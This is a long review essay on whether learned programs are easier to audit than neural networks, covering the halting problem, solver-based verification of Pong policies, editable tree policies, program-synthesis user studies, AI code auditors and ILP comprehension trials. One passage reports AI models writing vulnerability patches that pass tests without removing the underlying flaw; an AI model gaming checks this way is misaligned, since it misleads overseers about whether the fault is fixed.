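The standard examples are Turing machines, which are very simple idealised computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head positioned over one cell, and a few internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this five-state machine in 1989:

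| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | write 1, move right, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

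Anyone can carry out a step, and the halting condition is also easy to find. The machine halts only when it reads a 0 in state E, and it enters E only from C, after reading a 1 and moving left. So it halts once it is in state C reading a 1 with a 0 immediately to the left. Starting in state A on a tape of zeros, it first reads a 1 in state C at step 6, but the cell to the left also holds a 1, so it continues. It halts at step 47,176,870. A reader would not guess that number from the table, and the obvious way to find it is to run the machine.

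The busy beaver problem is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with a given number of states can take before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. A five-state machine has at most ten entries in its table. Researchers suspected for decades that Marxen and Buntrock's machine was the five-state record holder, but to prove it, they had to show that every other five-state machine either halts no later or never halts. An international collaboration did this in 2024, 35 years after the machine's discovery. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines and has been verified with the proof-checking software Coq.

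Scott Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* describes a six-state machine, found in 2022, that takes more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). In 2025 a contributor known as mxdys found one that runs for vastly longer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), it's physically impossible to write out the numbers involved in standard notation.

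The six-state problem is still open. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 machines whose behaviour nobody had settled, counting equivalent machines once. The site's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports a clear rise in the number of machines solved in September, largely because of AI solvers.

One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose table amounts to a short procedure:

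1. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
3. Halt if the counter is below 0.
4. Otherwise, multiply the number by 1.5, round down and return to step 2.

The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the counter is then at 10. If even and odd numbers keep appearing about equally often, the counter rises by half a point per round on average, so the machine almost certainly never halts. But nobody has proved this, so a reader with a complete description in plain words still can't establish whether the program will halt.

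Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program halts. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist. Some machines never halt, but the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for February describes one with 493 states.

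These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence about typical learned programs. Busy beaver researchers look for the most extreme of about 63 trillion possible five-state tables, many of them equivalent, while a synthesizer looks for a program that fits some examples and usually prefers a short one. Designers can also exclude endless loops. Many DSLs have no loops, or only loops that go through a list once, so every program in them halts. The racing controller that Verma and colleagues found does a few sums each time it runs, so an auditor knows it will finish.

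However, even a program without loops runs in a loop when it controls something, because each action changes the next sensor reading. The Mountain Car policy with three formulas contains no loop, but to find its fault by reading, an auditor has to follow a slow car for dozens of steps. A neural network controlling the same car would be no easier to predict, so the busy beaver results give no reason to prefer a network.

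Turing's result also concerns someone who must answer correctly about every program. An auditor has an easier task because they can reject a program they don't understand and ask for another. Often many programs fit the same examples, so a more readable one may well exist.

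## The case that programs help because tools can work on them

An auditor who can't follow a program can have a machine do most of the reading instead of rejecting the program. Some researchers see this as the main advantage of programs over neural networks. Auditors can run a program on chosen inputs, prove that it has a certain property, or change one line and see what happens. These checks depend more on the program's exact form than on its readability.

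Testing a policy by running it works as well for a neural network as for a program. A few hundred runs from random starting states would expose a Mountain Car policy that gets stuck in the valley, whether it consists of three formulas or a million weights. A program's intermediate values are easier to interpret, but any larger advantage has to come from proving properties of the program or editing it.

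### A proof that a policy never loses

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for distilling a neural network into a decision tree that a solver can check. A solver is software that takes a set of formulas and either finds numbers that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

VIPER uses the distillation loop that Kohler and colleagues later adopted, but it gives some states more weight than others. In the Atari game Pong, a player moves a paddle to return a ball. A wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but it loses the point when the ball is about to pass. VIPER therefore weights each state by V − Q, where V is the future reward if the network keeps playing and Q is the future reward if the next move is the worst one available. On Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes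 (questions and answers), while distillation without the weights needed 7,967.

The proof concerns a simpler version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. Five numbers describe its state: the ball's position and velocity, each in two directions, and the paddle's position. Bastani and colleagues trained a network with 600 neurons to play this game, and VIPER turned it into a tree with 31 nodes. Both reached the maximum score in tests. The property to prove was that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is between 1 and 2. The method has four steps:

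1. List the cases. Each path through the tree leads to one action and applies to a region of states that a few inequalities describe. Combined with the rules for bouncing, this gives a list of cases, in each of which the next state is a linear function of the current one.
2. Copy the list 40 times, once for each time step. The screen is 20 units high, so even the slowest ball needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back up.
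3. Add the statement that the ball starts in the upper half and does not return there within those 40 steps.
4. Have the solver look for numbers that satisfy everything. If it finds some, they describe a game that the tree loses. If there are none, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

The solver found a game that the tree loses. When the ball starts close to one side, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. From this game, the researchers identified a region of states where the tree took a clearly bad action, and they added a condition at the top of the tree that selects a safer one. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also removed the fault. Each check took less than five seconds and covered every starting state in the permitted range, which no number of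 test games can do.

The original network did not lose this game, so the distillation may have introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network would lose other games. The proof is a reason to replace the network with the tree, but it is not evidence about the network itself.

A proof also requires equations that describe how the policy's environment behaves. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari's Pong, so they couldn't prove that the 769-node tree never loses. For cart-pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, they proved that a three-node tree keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified equations.

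Finally, a solver checks only the property that someone has written down. Another cart-pole tree and the network it came from both had perfect scores, but the score measured only whether the pole didn't fall. Neither policy was stable, meaning that neither would bring the pole to rest upright. The researchers noticed this because they tried to prove stability, and they then had to train a new tree from a different controller.

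### How much faster are proofs about trees?

Bastani and colleagues checked a weaker property of the 769-node tree, its robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the policy chooses a different action. The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. They ran the same check on a neural network with Reluplex, a tool made for networks. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of the states, and was still unfinished after an hour at the fifth.

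Kohler and colleagues object that trees and networks are verified with very different software, which makes it hard to draw conclusions from comparing their verification times. A slow tool could make networks look harder to verify than they are. In their own experiment, they therefore timed only networks, using the same verifier for all of them and 500 random queries per task. Verification time rose roughly exponentially with network size.

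The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact ratio, but part of the gap doesn't depend on the software. To find the nearest state where a tree acts differently, a program can check the tree's answers one at a time, because each applies to a simple box of states. A tree with ten times as many nodes takes about ten times as long, and the 7,967-node tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state. In a typical network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 20 units have about a million possible on-off combinations. Verifiers can rule out most combinations early, but in the worst case the work doubles with each added unit.

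Trees lose some of this advantage when the property covers many time steps. The 31-node tree has 16 possible answers, so 40 steps allow about 10⁴⁸ sequences of answers. The solver finished in seconds because almost all of those sequences are impossible in the game. A larger tree in a more complicated game might be harder to check.

### Changing one line

A tree with 769 nodes is too large for anyone to take in. This hardly matters to an auditor who relies on a solver, but it does matter to someone who wants to edit the policy. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) criticise VIPER's trees for this reason in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their own system, INTERPRETER, limits the size of the tree and prints it as "if" and "else" statements in Python. The tree's tests can compare two inputs, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle,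 and the system drops inputs that never change. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they came from on six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues also found that VIPER's weights did not affect tree size on Atari's Pong, contrary to what Bastani and colleagues had found.

According to its manual, the aim of the game Seaquest is to rescue divers with a submarine. But the reward comes from shooting enemies, so neither the network nor the program learned to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top of a 32-node program to move the submarine up whenever the first diver's horizontal position is greater than zero. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

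Because the line comes first, its direct effect is easy to state. The submarine moves up when the condition holds, and otherwise the program chooses its action as before. But a programmer could put the same line in front of a neural network, so the Seaquest result is weak evidence that programs have an advantage.

The edit to Pong is better evidence because it changed the policy internally. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated, and one of the program's six conditions used the opponent's height. Many policies that rely on this correlation fail when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced "enemy" with "ball" in that condition. The program then played the normal game as well as before and no longer got worse against the motionless opponent. An earlier project had to hide the opponent and retrain the network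 to get the same result.

The researchers knew about both problems from that earlier project, so these edits show how little work it takes to repair a program once someone knows what is wrong. A reader could also have found the problem in the Pong program by searching for the word "enemy". Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate policies for Pong, and INTERPRETER's program scored higher than the policies from three other methods on how well the practitioners could check the agent's reasons. The study did not require them to find a fault.

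In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi and colleagues (2021) had other people edit the programs written by their system, LEAPS. These programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. A neural network first learns to arrange programs on a kind of map, with programs that behave similarly close together. LEAPS then searches the map for a program with a high reward.

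The participants were not experts but had a basic understanding of programming. They received three programs that did their tasks imperfectly and could change up to three or five statements. The screen replayed the robot's movements and showed the new reward after each change. The mean rewards were:

| Task | Learned program | After 3 edits | After 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add markers where there already are some | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
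| Visit the four corners | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Those percentages are high in large part because the starting value in the second task was low. In absolute terms, the mean reward rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five. They thank three participants in the paper, so the sample was tiny.

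The paper also prints some of the edited programs. The learned program for the four corners consists almost entirely of right turns, about thirty of them, with one step forward and one marker. The participant inserted a loop that repeats four times, each time going nine steps forward, putting down a marker and turning right, and left most of the useless turns in place. In effect, this participant wrote a correct program inside the learned one, which requires knowing how to solve the task but not much understanding of the original code.

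### Aids for judging synthesized code

Three user studies tested tools that help people steer a synthesizer or judge its results. *Programming Not Only by Example* divided 32 developers into three groups. When the synthesizer produced a wrong program, one group could only supply another example, one could only mark parts of the code to keep or remove, and one could do both.

On the task of counting non-empty lines, the median time per round was 61 seconds for the group that could only mark parts and 168 seconds for the group that could only give examples. But the marking group needed many more rounds, and total times did not differ significantly. The marking group also made more mistakes. Over three tasks, 6 of the 24 programs it accepted were wrong, compared with 4 of 32 in the examples group and 5 of 29 in the group with both options. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but the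 researchers have a plausible explanation. The screen showed the program's intermediate values for each example, so people who could not add examples saw the program run only on the first one. Nine participants volunteered that seeing these values helped them, calling them anything from "helpful" to "lifesaving".

*Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that shows users how a synthesizer searches for a program. The synthesizer writes regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and can try more than 20,000 of them in 20 seconds. Users could watch a chart of its progress, read samples of the patterns it had tried, or open a tree of all the paths it had explored and mark which paths it should avoid or try first. Eighteen students each did one task with this tool and another with a conventional synthesizer, with 20 minutes per task.

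With the new tool, 11 of the 18 students reached a correct pattern, compared with 5 using the conventional one, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant on the two harder tasks, where 5 of 12 succeeded with the tool and none of 12 without it. This is evidence that people can guide a search better when they can see it. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the students would notice a pattern that fitted their examples but was wrong, which an auditor has to do.

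*Explainable Program Synthesis by Localizing Specifications* (Nazari, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an aid that comes closer to an audit tool. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and the tool works out what the specification requires of each part of the code. Suppose a user asks for a function f with f(1, 2) = 3, f(2, 3) = 5 and f(1, 0) = 2. The synthesizer returns "if x ≥ y then x + 1, else x + y". If the user selects "x + 1", the tool shows that this part only has to give 2 when x is 1 and y is 0. The expression y + 2 would also do this, so the user learns that only one example supports this branch.

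The tool also helps with functions that a synthesizer has invented. DreamCoder, a system that builds its own library of functions, wrote a sorting program that calls a helper with an uninformative name. According to the tool, the helper must return 1 for the list [1], 2 for [2, 1], 7 for [2, 7, 1] and 9 for [9, 2, 7, 1], so it evidently finds the largest element. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name the helper, it suggested "find_smallest_element", which contradicts these examples. The tool partly answers Wentworth's objection about unlabelled parts, because it gives readers evidence of what a part does, so they don't have to trust a label.

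Nazari and colleagues tested the tool with 20 graduate students, 18 of whom provided complete data. The students decided which programs met a specification, explained code, named functions and corrected faults, both with and without the tool. With it, their accuracy was 90% higher in relative terms and they took 34% less time. But when the tool was used on a correct part of a faulty program, the fault was elsewhere, so the tool returned a message that nothing could satisfy the requirement there. Only two students explained such a message acceptably.

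The students could use any resources, but only one tried to run the code. This student filled it with print statements, couldn't make sense of the output and failed the task. Some of the others hadn't thought of running the code, and some said it was hard to guess reasonable inputs for functions they didn't understand. So people asked to judge a program may not run it, even though anyone can, and an audit that depends on tools has to include the tools from the start.

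### AI systems as readers of code

AI systems can now do much of the reading, and they have found flaws that human review had missed or failed to resolve. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a major flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. The bug was two years old and had stumped human developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system whose code anyone can read, but notes that people were already publicly discussing a third of them.

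People had written most of this code over many years, and there was far more of it than in a typical synthesized program. A short program should be easier for an AI system to read, but its faults often can't be identified from the code alone. No program should let strangers take control of it, so a security flaw is a fault whatever the program is for, but "Take the fourth element" is a fault only if the user wanted the last one, which the code doesn't show. To find the fault in the Mountain Car program, an AI system would also need the equations of motion. Someone has to supply this information whether a person or an AI system reads the program.

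### Whom the auditor has to trust

An auditor who uses a solver has to trust that the solver works, that the formulas correctly describe the policy and its environment, and that the property being checked is the right one. People still have to judge whether the property is right, and they may be no better at judging specifications than at judging programs. But the auditor knows exactly what the solver has established.

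An AI reader gives no such guarantee. This matters less when it reports a fault, because others can check the report. Anyone can replay the losing game of Pong and watch the paddle miss, and a working demonstration confirms a security flaw, whoever found it. The lack of a guarantee matters much more when the AI reports nothing, because it may have overlooked faults, whereas a solver that finishes without finding a counterexample has shown that none exists within the model it was given.

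An AI model that audits code may overlook many flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three AI models examine the same three open-source projects with the same procedure. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and other irrelevant reports. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by only one. On average, each model found about 39% of the issues, so an auditor who used only one model would have missed most of them. The small overlap also suggests that all three models missed many issues, since models that had found nearly everything would have found mostly the same things.

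People can now run such an audit without being able to read the code. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin. Otto chose to look for flaws and reported the result, but the AI models supplied the knowledge of code. That was enough to find a flaw that others could confirm, but it would not be enough to certify that the plugin was safe, because someone who can't read the code has little basis for judging how thorough the search was.

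Repairs need more trust than fault reports, because a bad repair can hide a fault or add another. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models from 2026 repair six serious vulnerabilities under varying conditions. They counted a repair as successful if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change what the software did. Few repairs met this standard. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that such repairs need oversight from skilled engineers who know the code, so someone still has to read the code.

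## Do people learn from the rules that machines learn?

Someone who has to approve a program needs to understand it, and researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have tested whether people understand the rules that their systems learn. The tests are based on three levels of machine learning that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. Learning is weak if a system's predictions improve with more data, and strong if the system also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form. It is ultra-strong if the system also teaches its rule to people, who then do better than people who study only the training data.

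A neural network normally meets only the weak standard, while a synthesized program meets the strong one once the machine prints it. Early work on chess gave some reason to doubt that such a program will also meet the ultra-strong standard, though people implicitly assume it will when they call learned programs legible by construction. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early systems that learned decision trees for chess endgames so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees.

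### A reading test for programs

Nearly thirty years passed before anyone tested a system against the ultra-strong standard. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) attributed the delay to the lack of a way to measure understanding. They based their measure on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. They defined the comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S, P), as the mean accuracy with which people from S classify new, randomly drawn cases after studying P briefly, without being able to look at it again.

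By this definition, comprehensibility depends on the readers as well as the program. The definition also fits some parts of an audit better than others. People score well if they can work out single outputs or summarise the rule well enough to answer without following its steps. Finding a fault is a different task, which these trials did not test. The researchers taught rules they took to be correct and measured how well people applied them. They compared people who had the rules with people who had only examples. No group had a neural network, so the trials can show whether people understand learned rules, but not whether they understand them better than they would a network.

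### Family relations under unfamiliar names

The first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues used family relations. Participants saw a family tree, a list of facts about who is whose father or mother, and a program that defined a relation called "p". For grandparent, one version of the program has four rules, because both the grandparent and the parent in between can be a father or a mother. The other version first defines a helper, "p1", which holds if the first person is the father or mother of the second. It then needs only one more rule, by which p holds between X and Y if p1 holds between X and some Z, and between Z and Y. When a system makes up a helper like p1, ILP researchers call it an invented predicate.

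The researchers analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students who had all passed a course in Prolog, a language for writing logical rules. Some students saw ordinary words and names, while others saw the same facts with "q1" and "q2" in place of "father" and "mother", and two-letter strings in place of people's names. Each student answered seven questions about each of four relations and suggested a name for p.

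To measure a program's length, the researchers count every occurrence of a predicate, function or variable. The table applies this count to the programs they print and adds the students' results:

| Relation | Symbols without helper | Symbols with helper | Students who named it correctly | Mean score if correct | Mean score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
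| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The helper makes the great-grandparent program a quarter as long, but it had little measurable effect on understanding. With the helper, scores on that program rose only among students who were not given familiar names and who answered the questions before thinking of a name for p. Their gain of about 1.6 points out of 7 was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Muggleton and colleagues also conclude that familiar names made the programs easier to understand, but they don't report separate scores for the two sets of names.

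Students who named a relation correctly scored between 1 and 2.7 points higher than those who named it wrongly. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, or too broad, such as "related" for ancestor. It isn't clear that finding the name helped, because students who are good at logic may do well at both naming relations and answering questions. Asking students to think of a name before they answered did not improve their scores.

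The ancestor program was the hardest, though it is one of the shortest. It defines X as an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y or a parent of an ancestor of Y. Across all 78 students, the mean score was about 4.2 for this program and between 5.7 and 6.2 for the other three. Students who misnamed it scored 3.08, when guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would earn about 2.5. Everyone saw this program last, so fatigue may have contributed, but a likely cause is that the definition refers to itself. ILP systems rely on such definitions to write very short programs, such as the two rules that find the last letter of a word of any length, so the feature that keeps these programs short may also make them hard to read.

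These scores probably overstate comprehensibility as the researchers define it. Under their definition, people classify new cases without looking at the program again, but in this experiment the rules reappeared on the page with the first question.

Invented predicates have no meaningful names, so one remedy is to have a language model name them. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* because naming predicates by hand takes an expert in the subject, who usually isn't available. One of their examples is a program that predicts which professor advises which student. It contains a relation called "r_1_1", which holds if the professor and student have published together within a project. Gentili and colleagues suggest calling it "collaborated on". They tested several language models on hand-crafted rules and found the suggested names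 promising. But language models can get names wrong, as GPT-4 did when Nazari and colleagues asked it to name a helper in DreamCoder's sorting program.

### A rule that students could use but not find

In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem about which reactions give off heat. An ILP system called Metagol had learned four rules for it from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 students with a good background in Prolog and logic.

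One group of 22 students first tried to find the rules from the same examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and one was right. The researchers left this student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test about new cases. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. A second group of 21 students saw the rules without searching for them first, and averaged 4.33. The difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant.

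Practice on the first test can't explain most of the improvement, because the second group had no practice and still scored much higher than 1.76. Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It is good evidence that people can apply a rule they could not have found themselves. But the starting score is below chance for yes-or-no questions, so some students had probably given up or were following a wrong rule. This makes the improvement look larger than it would if they had started at chance.

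The absolute scores are less encouraging. In the second group, students who could read Prolog and had four short, correct rules still got 38% of the answers wrong. In the first experiment, the average score for grandparent was about 5.9 out of 7, or 16% wrong. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Wentworth's argument about the sprinkler diagram. The rules had the same logic, but people did worse when the labels no longer showed what the rules were about.

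### How much of a rule people can take in

Ai and colleagues then asked whether a learned rule can also make people less accurate. They define the rule's explanatory effect as the accuracy of people who study examples with an explanation based on the rule, minus the accuracy of people who study the examples alone. If the first group gets 60% of new cases right and the second gets 70%, the effect is −10 percentage points and the explanation is harmful.

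Ai and colleagues expect explanations to help only within a "cognitive window", which limits both the size of a rule and the effort of using it. To set the limit on size, they assume that people learn a rule by searching through the possible ones. Suppose that each clause of a rule follows one of m templates, each with a conclusion and at most j conditions. The learner fills the template's places (at most 1 + j) from p known concepts, so there are at most m × p^(1+j) possible clauses and m^n × p^((1+j)n) possible rules of n clauses. If n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can take in, the second figure is the group's limit, and Ai and colleagues expect any rule from a larger set of possible rules to do harm.

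Their example has four templates, each with up to two conditions, and two concepts. This gives 1,024 possibilities for two clauses, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven.

To estimate the effort of using a rule, they add up the symbols that a person has to keep in mind while applying it. A variable costs 1, a constant costs as many points as it has characters, and a statement costs 1 plus the cost of everything in it. A noughts-and-crosses board costs 10, which is 1 for the board and 1 for each of its nine squares. Finding one legal move from a given board then costs:

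- 12 for the question, made up of 1 for "move", 10 for the board and 1 for the unknown result
- 21 for the answer, made up of 1 for "move" and 10 each for the old and new boards
- 1 for noting that the answer is true

The total is 34. According to the theory, a rule can help only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem with the fewest concepts needed. For noughts and crosses, those concepts are making a move and recognising a win.

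The researchers' ILP system, MIPlain, has one more concept, a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It learned three rules for the player who starts:

1. To win in one move, make a move that completes a line.
2. To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
3. To win in three moves, make a move that gives you one pair, so that after your opponent has blocked it, you can apply the rule for winning in two.

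The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, since anyone who knows the game already plays this way. The rule for winning in two moves saves a lot, because the player can count pairs instead of considering every possible reply. The rule for winning in three also saves effort, but it is seven clauses long once everything it refers to is written out.

### Better at two moves, worse at three

Ai and colleagues first tested these explanations on noughts and crosses itself, with students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect. They suggest that the adults already knew the game too well and that the pupils received more information than they could handle.

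They therefore designed the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses but are much harder to see. Participants answered 15 test questions, practised on nine positions and then answered 15 more. Everyone learned which moves in the practice positions were correct, but only one group also received explanations.

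The explanations were short texts and highlighted boards, not code. For a win in two moves, a text would explain that the chosen territory gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent none, and that the other move doesn't. The researchers translated MIPlain's rules into these texts with some manual adjustments. The trial therefore tested how well people learn from the researchers' translation of the rules, and provides little evidence of how well they would read the program.

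Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first test score was within one standard deviation of the mean. Of these, 29 had received explanations and 29 had not. Those who had received explanations did better than the others on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), but the groups did not differ on wins in one move. The performance of people who had received explanations fell on wins in three moves (p = 0.005).

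This pattern matches the theory, but the evidence for it is limited. With three kinds of question, a strict correction for multiple tests would require p below about 0.017, so the harm would still be significant but the benefit would not. The limit on size also comes partly from the results it is meant to explain. The researchers estimated how many clauses people could take in, two for online participants and four for students, from what participants in this same experiment wrote about their strategies. A student group from Bamberg adds almost no evidence, because only nine of its 13 members met the criterion for analysis, and only two of those nine had received no explanations.

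The written answers are more relevant to auditing, because an auditor has to be able to say what a rule does. Among online participants who had received explanations, 2 of 37 descriptions of wins in two moves met the researchers' standard for a good description, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. For wins in three moves, nobody in any group met the standard. These figures are probably low, because the researchers mostly asked about moves that participants had got wrong or hesitated over. Even so, they suggest that people can get better at a task without being able to state the rule that helped them.

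### The order of the lessons

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, used a more practical task. Participants had to sort fruits by weight, comparing two at a time on a balance. They also learned to merge two sorted rows into one. A version of Metagol had learned a three-clause program for merging, and the researchers turned the program into text and pictures that showed which fruits to compare and which to put down next.

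They recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. The 79 were in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned merging before sorting, and two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group received the explanations of merging.

People who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting in either order. Ai and colleagues predicted that the explanations would not help with merging, because the learned program is no easier to carry out than the simplest solution. The result agrees with that prediction, but a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a modest benefit.

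The researchers also see another kind of benefit in people's strategies, which they inferred from the order in which participants compared fruits. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, 7 of 20 people used something like quicksort at least once in training, and 13 of 20 did in the final test. Quicksort is an efficient method that splits the items into a lighter and a heavier group and then sorts each group. Answers that followed it scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.73 for the group's other answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect order.

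However, the group that learned merging first without explanations did at least as well. Its answers averaged 0.87 when they resembled merge sort, which builds up the order by repeated merging, and 0.83 when they didn't. The merging lesson was meant to lead people to merge sort, and the number who used it in this group rose from 2 to 9 out of 20. So the change in strategy is weak evidence that the explanations were useful.

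### Flowcharts from a learned policy

Learned rules have improved people's performance more clearly in research outside ILP. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) study how to decide what to find out before making a choice. Someone choosing an investment, for example, could look up the returns of each option first, drop the poor ones and check the fees only for the rest. Looking up information takes time, so a good strategy balances the quality of the final choice against the time spent reaching it.

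Reinforcement learning can find nearly optimal strategies for such problems, but people can't read the resulting policies. The researchers' method, AI-Interpret, records many of a policy's decisions and sorts them into clusters. It then looks for a simple logical rule that describes as many of the clusters as possible and still performs well. The rule lists alternative sets of conditions under which to look up a piece of information, and the participants received it as a flowchart.

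In three large experiments, each with a different kind of planning problem, people who received the flowcharts planned and decided significantly better. In a fourth, the flowcharts worked better than training with performance feedback, which included telling people the right decision after a mistake. This was a harder comparison than those in the ILP trials. One possible reason the flowcharts worked is that people can follow them step by step, whereas players of the Island Game had to work out a general rule from explanations of single moves and remember it.

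AI-Interpret gets simple rules partly by leaving out decisions that don't fit them. This suits someone who wants a good strategy, because the flowchart only has to work well. It would not suit someone auditing the original policy, because the decisions left out could include the faults. Rudin gives the same reason against explaining black boxes.

### Explanations that language models rated highly

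In the ILP trials, people had to turn the learned rules into explanations by hand, which takes expert effort for every new subject area. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. They were not looking for faults in the program behind the explanations. To test a point in the circuit, they supplied power there and saw whether the bulb lit up. The best test divides the gates that might be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates one from seven provides only 0.54.

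An ILP system called Hopper learned a program for choosing tests. Two language models trained on code then described the program in plain English, another language model combined their descriptions into an explanation, and three models rated the results. The three models rated these explanations above ones from a model that had not received the descriptions. For the Island Game and for merging, they also rated explanations made in the same way above the handmade ones from the earlier trials. The researchers checked the top quarter of the circuit explanations themselves and chose one for each of three lessons.

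They recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received the explanations from the language models and 42 received short ones written by experts. All then took tests on circuits, water pipes with a blockage and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41), so neither kind of explanation produced a measurable benefit overall.

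The researchers then divided participants by their score on the first question. Among the 56 who scored well, those given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given none (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The differences were large, about one standard deviation, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they tried several other ways of dividing the participants. The result justifies little more than another trial with short explanations.

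Ai and colleagues conclude that ratings by language models did not predict what people learned. They attribute this to the length of the explanations. The experts' three-sentence explanation for the last lesson tells the reader to compare the two groups that each test would produce and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model's version says the same in about 300 words and introduces four named tools, including an "Optimal Test Finder". The raters' instructions mentioned depth, creativity and level of detail, so the raters may have rated longer explanations more highly. However, the raters preferred machine-written explanations to handmade ones for the Island Game and merging, while the people in this trial learned about circuits. The trial therefore shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee that people will learn, but not that people learn less from the explanations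 that models prefer.

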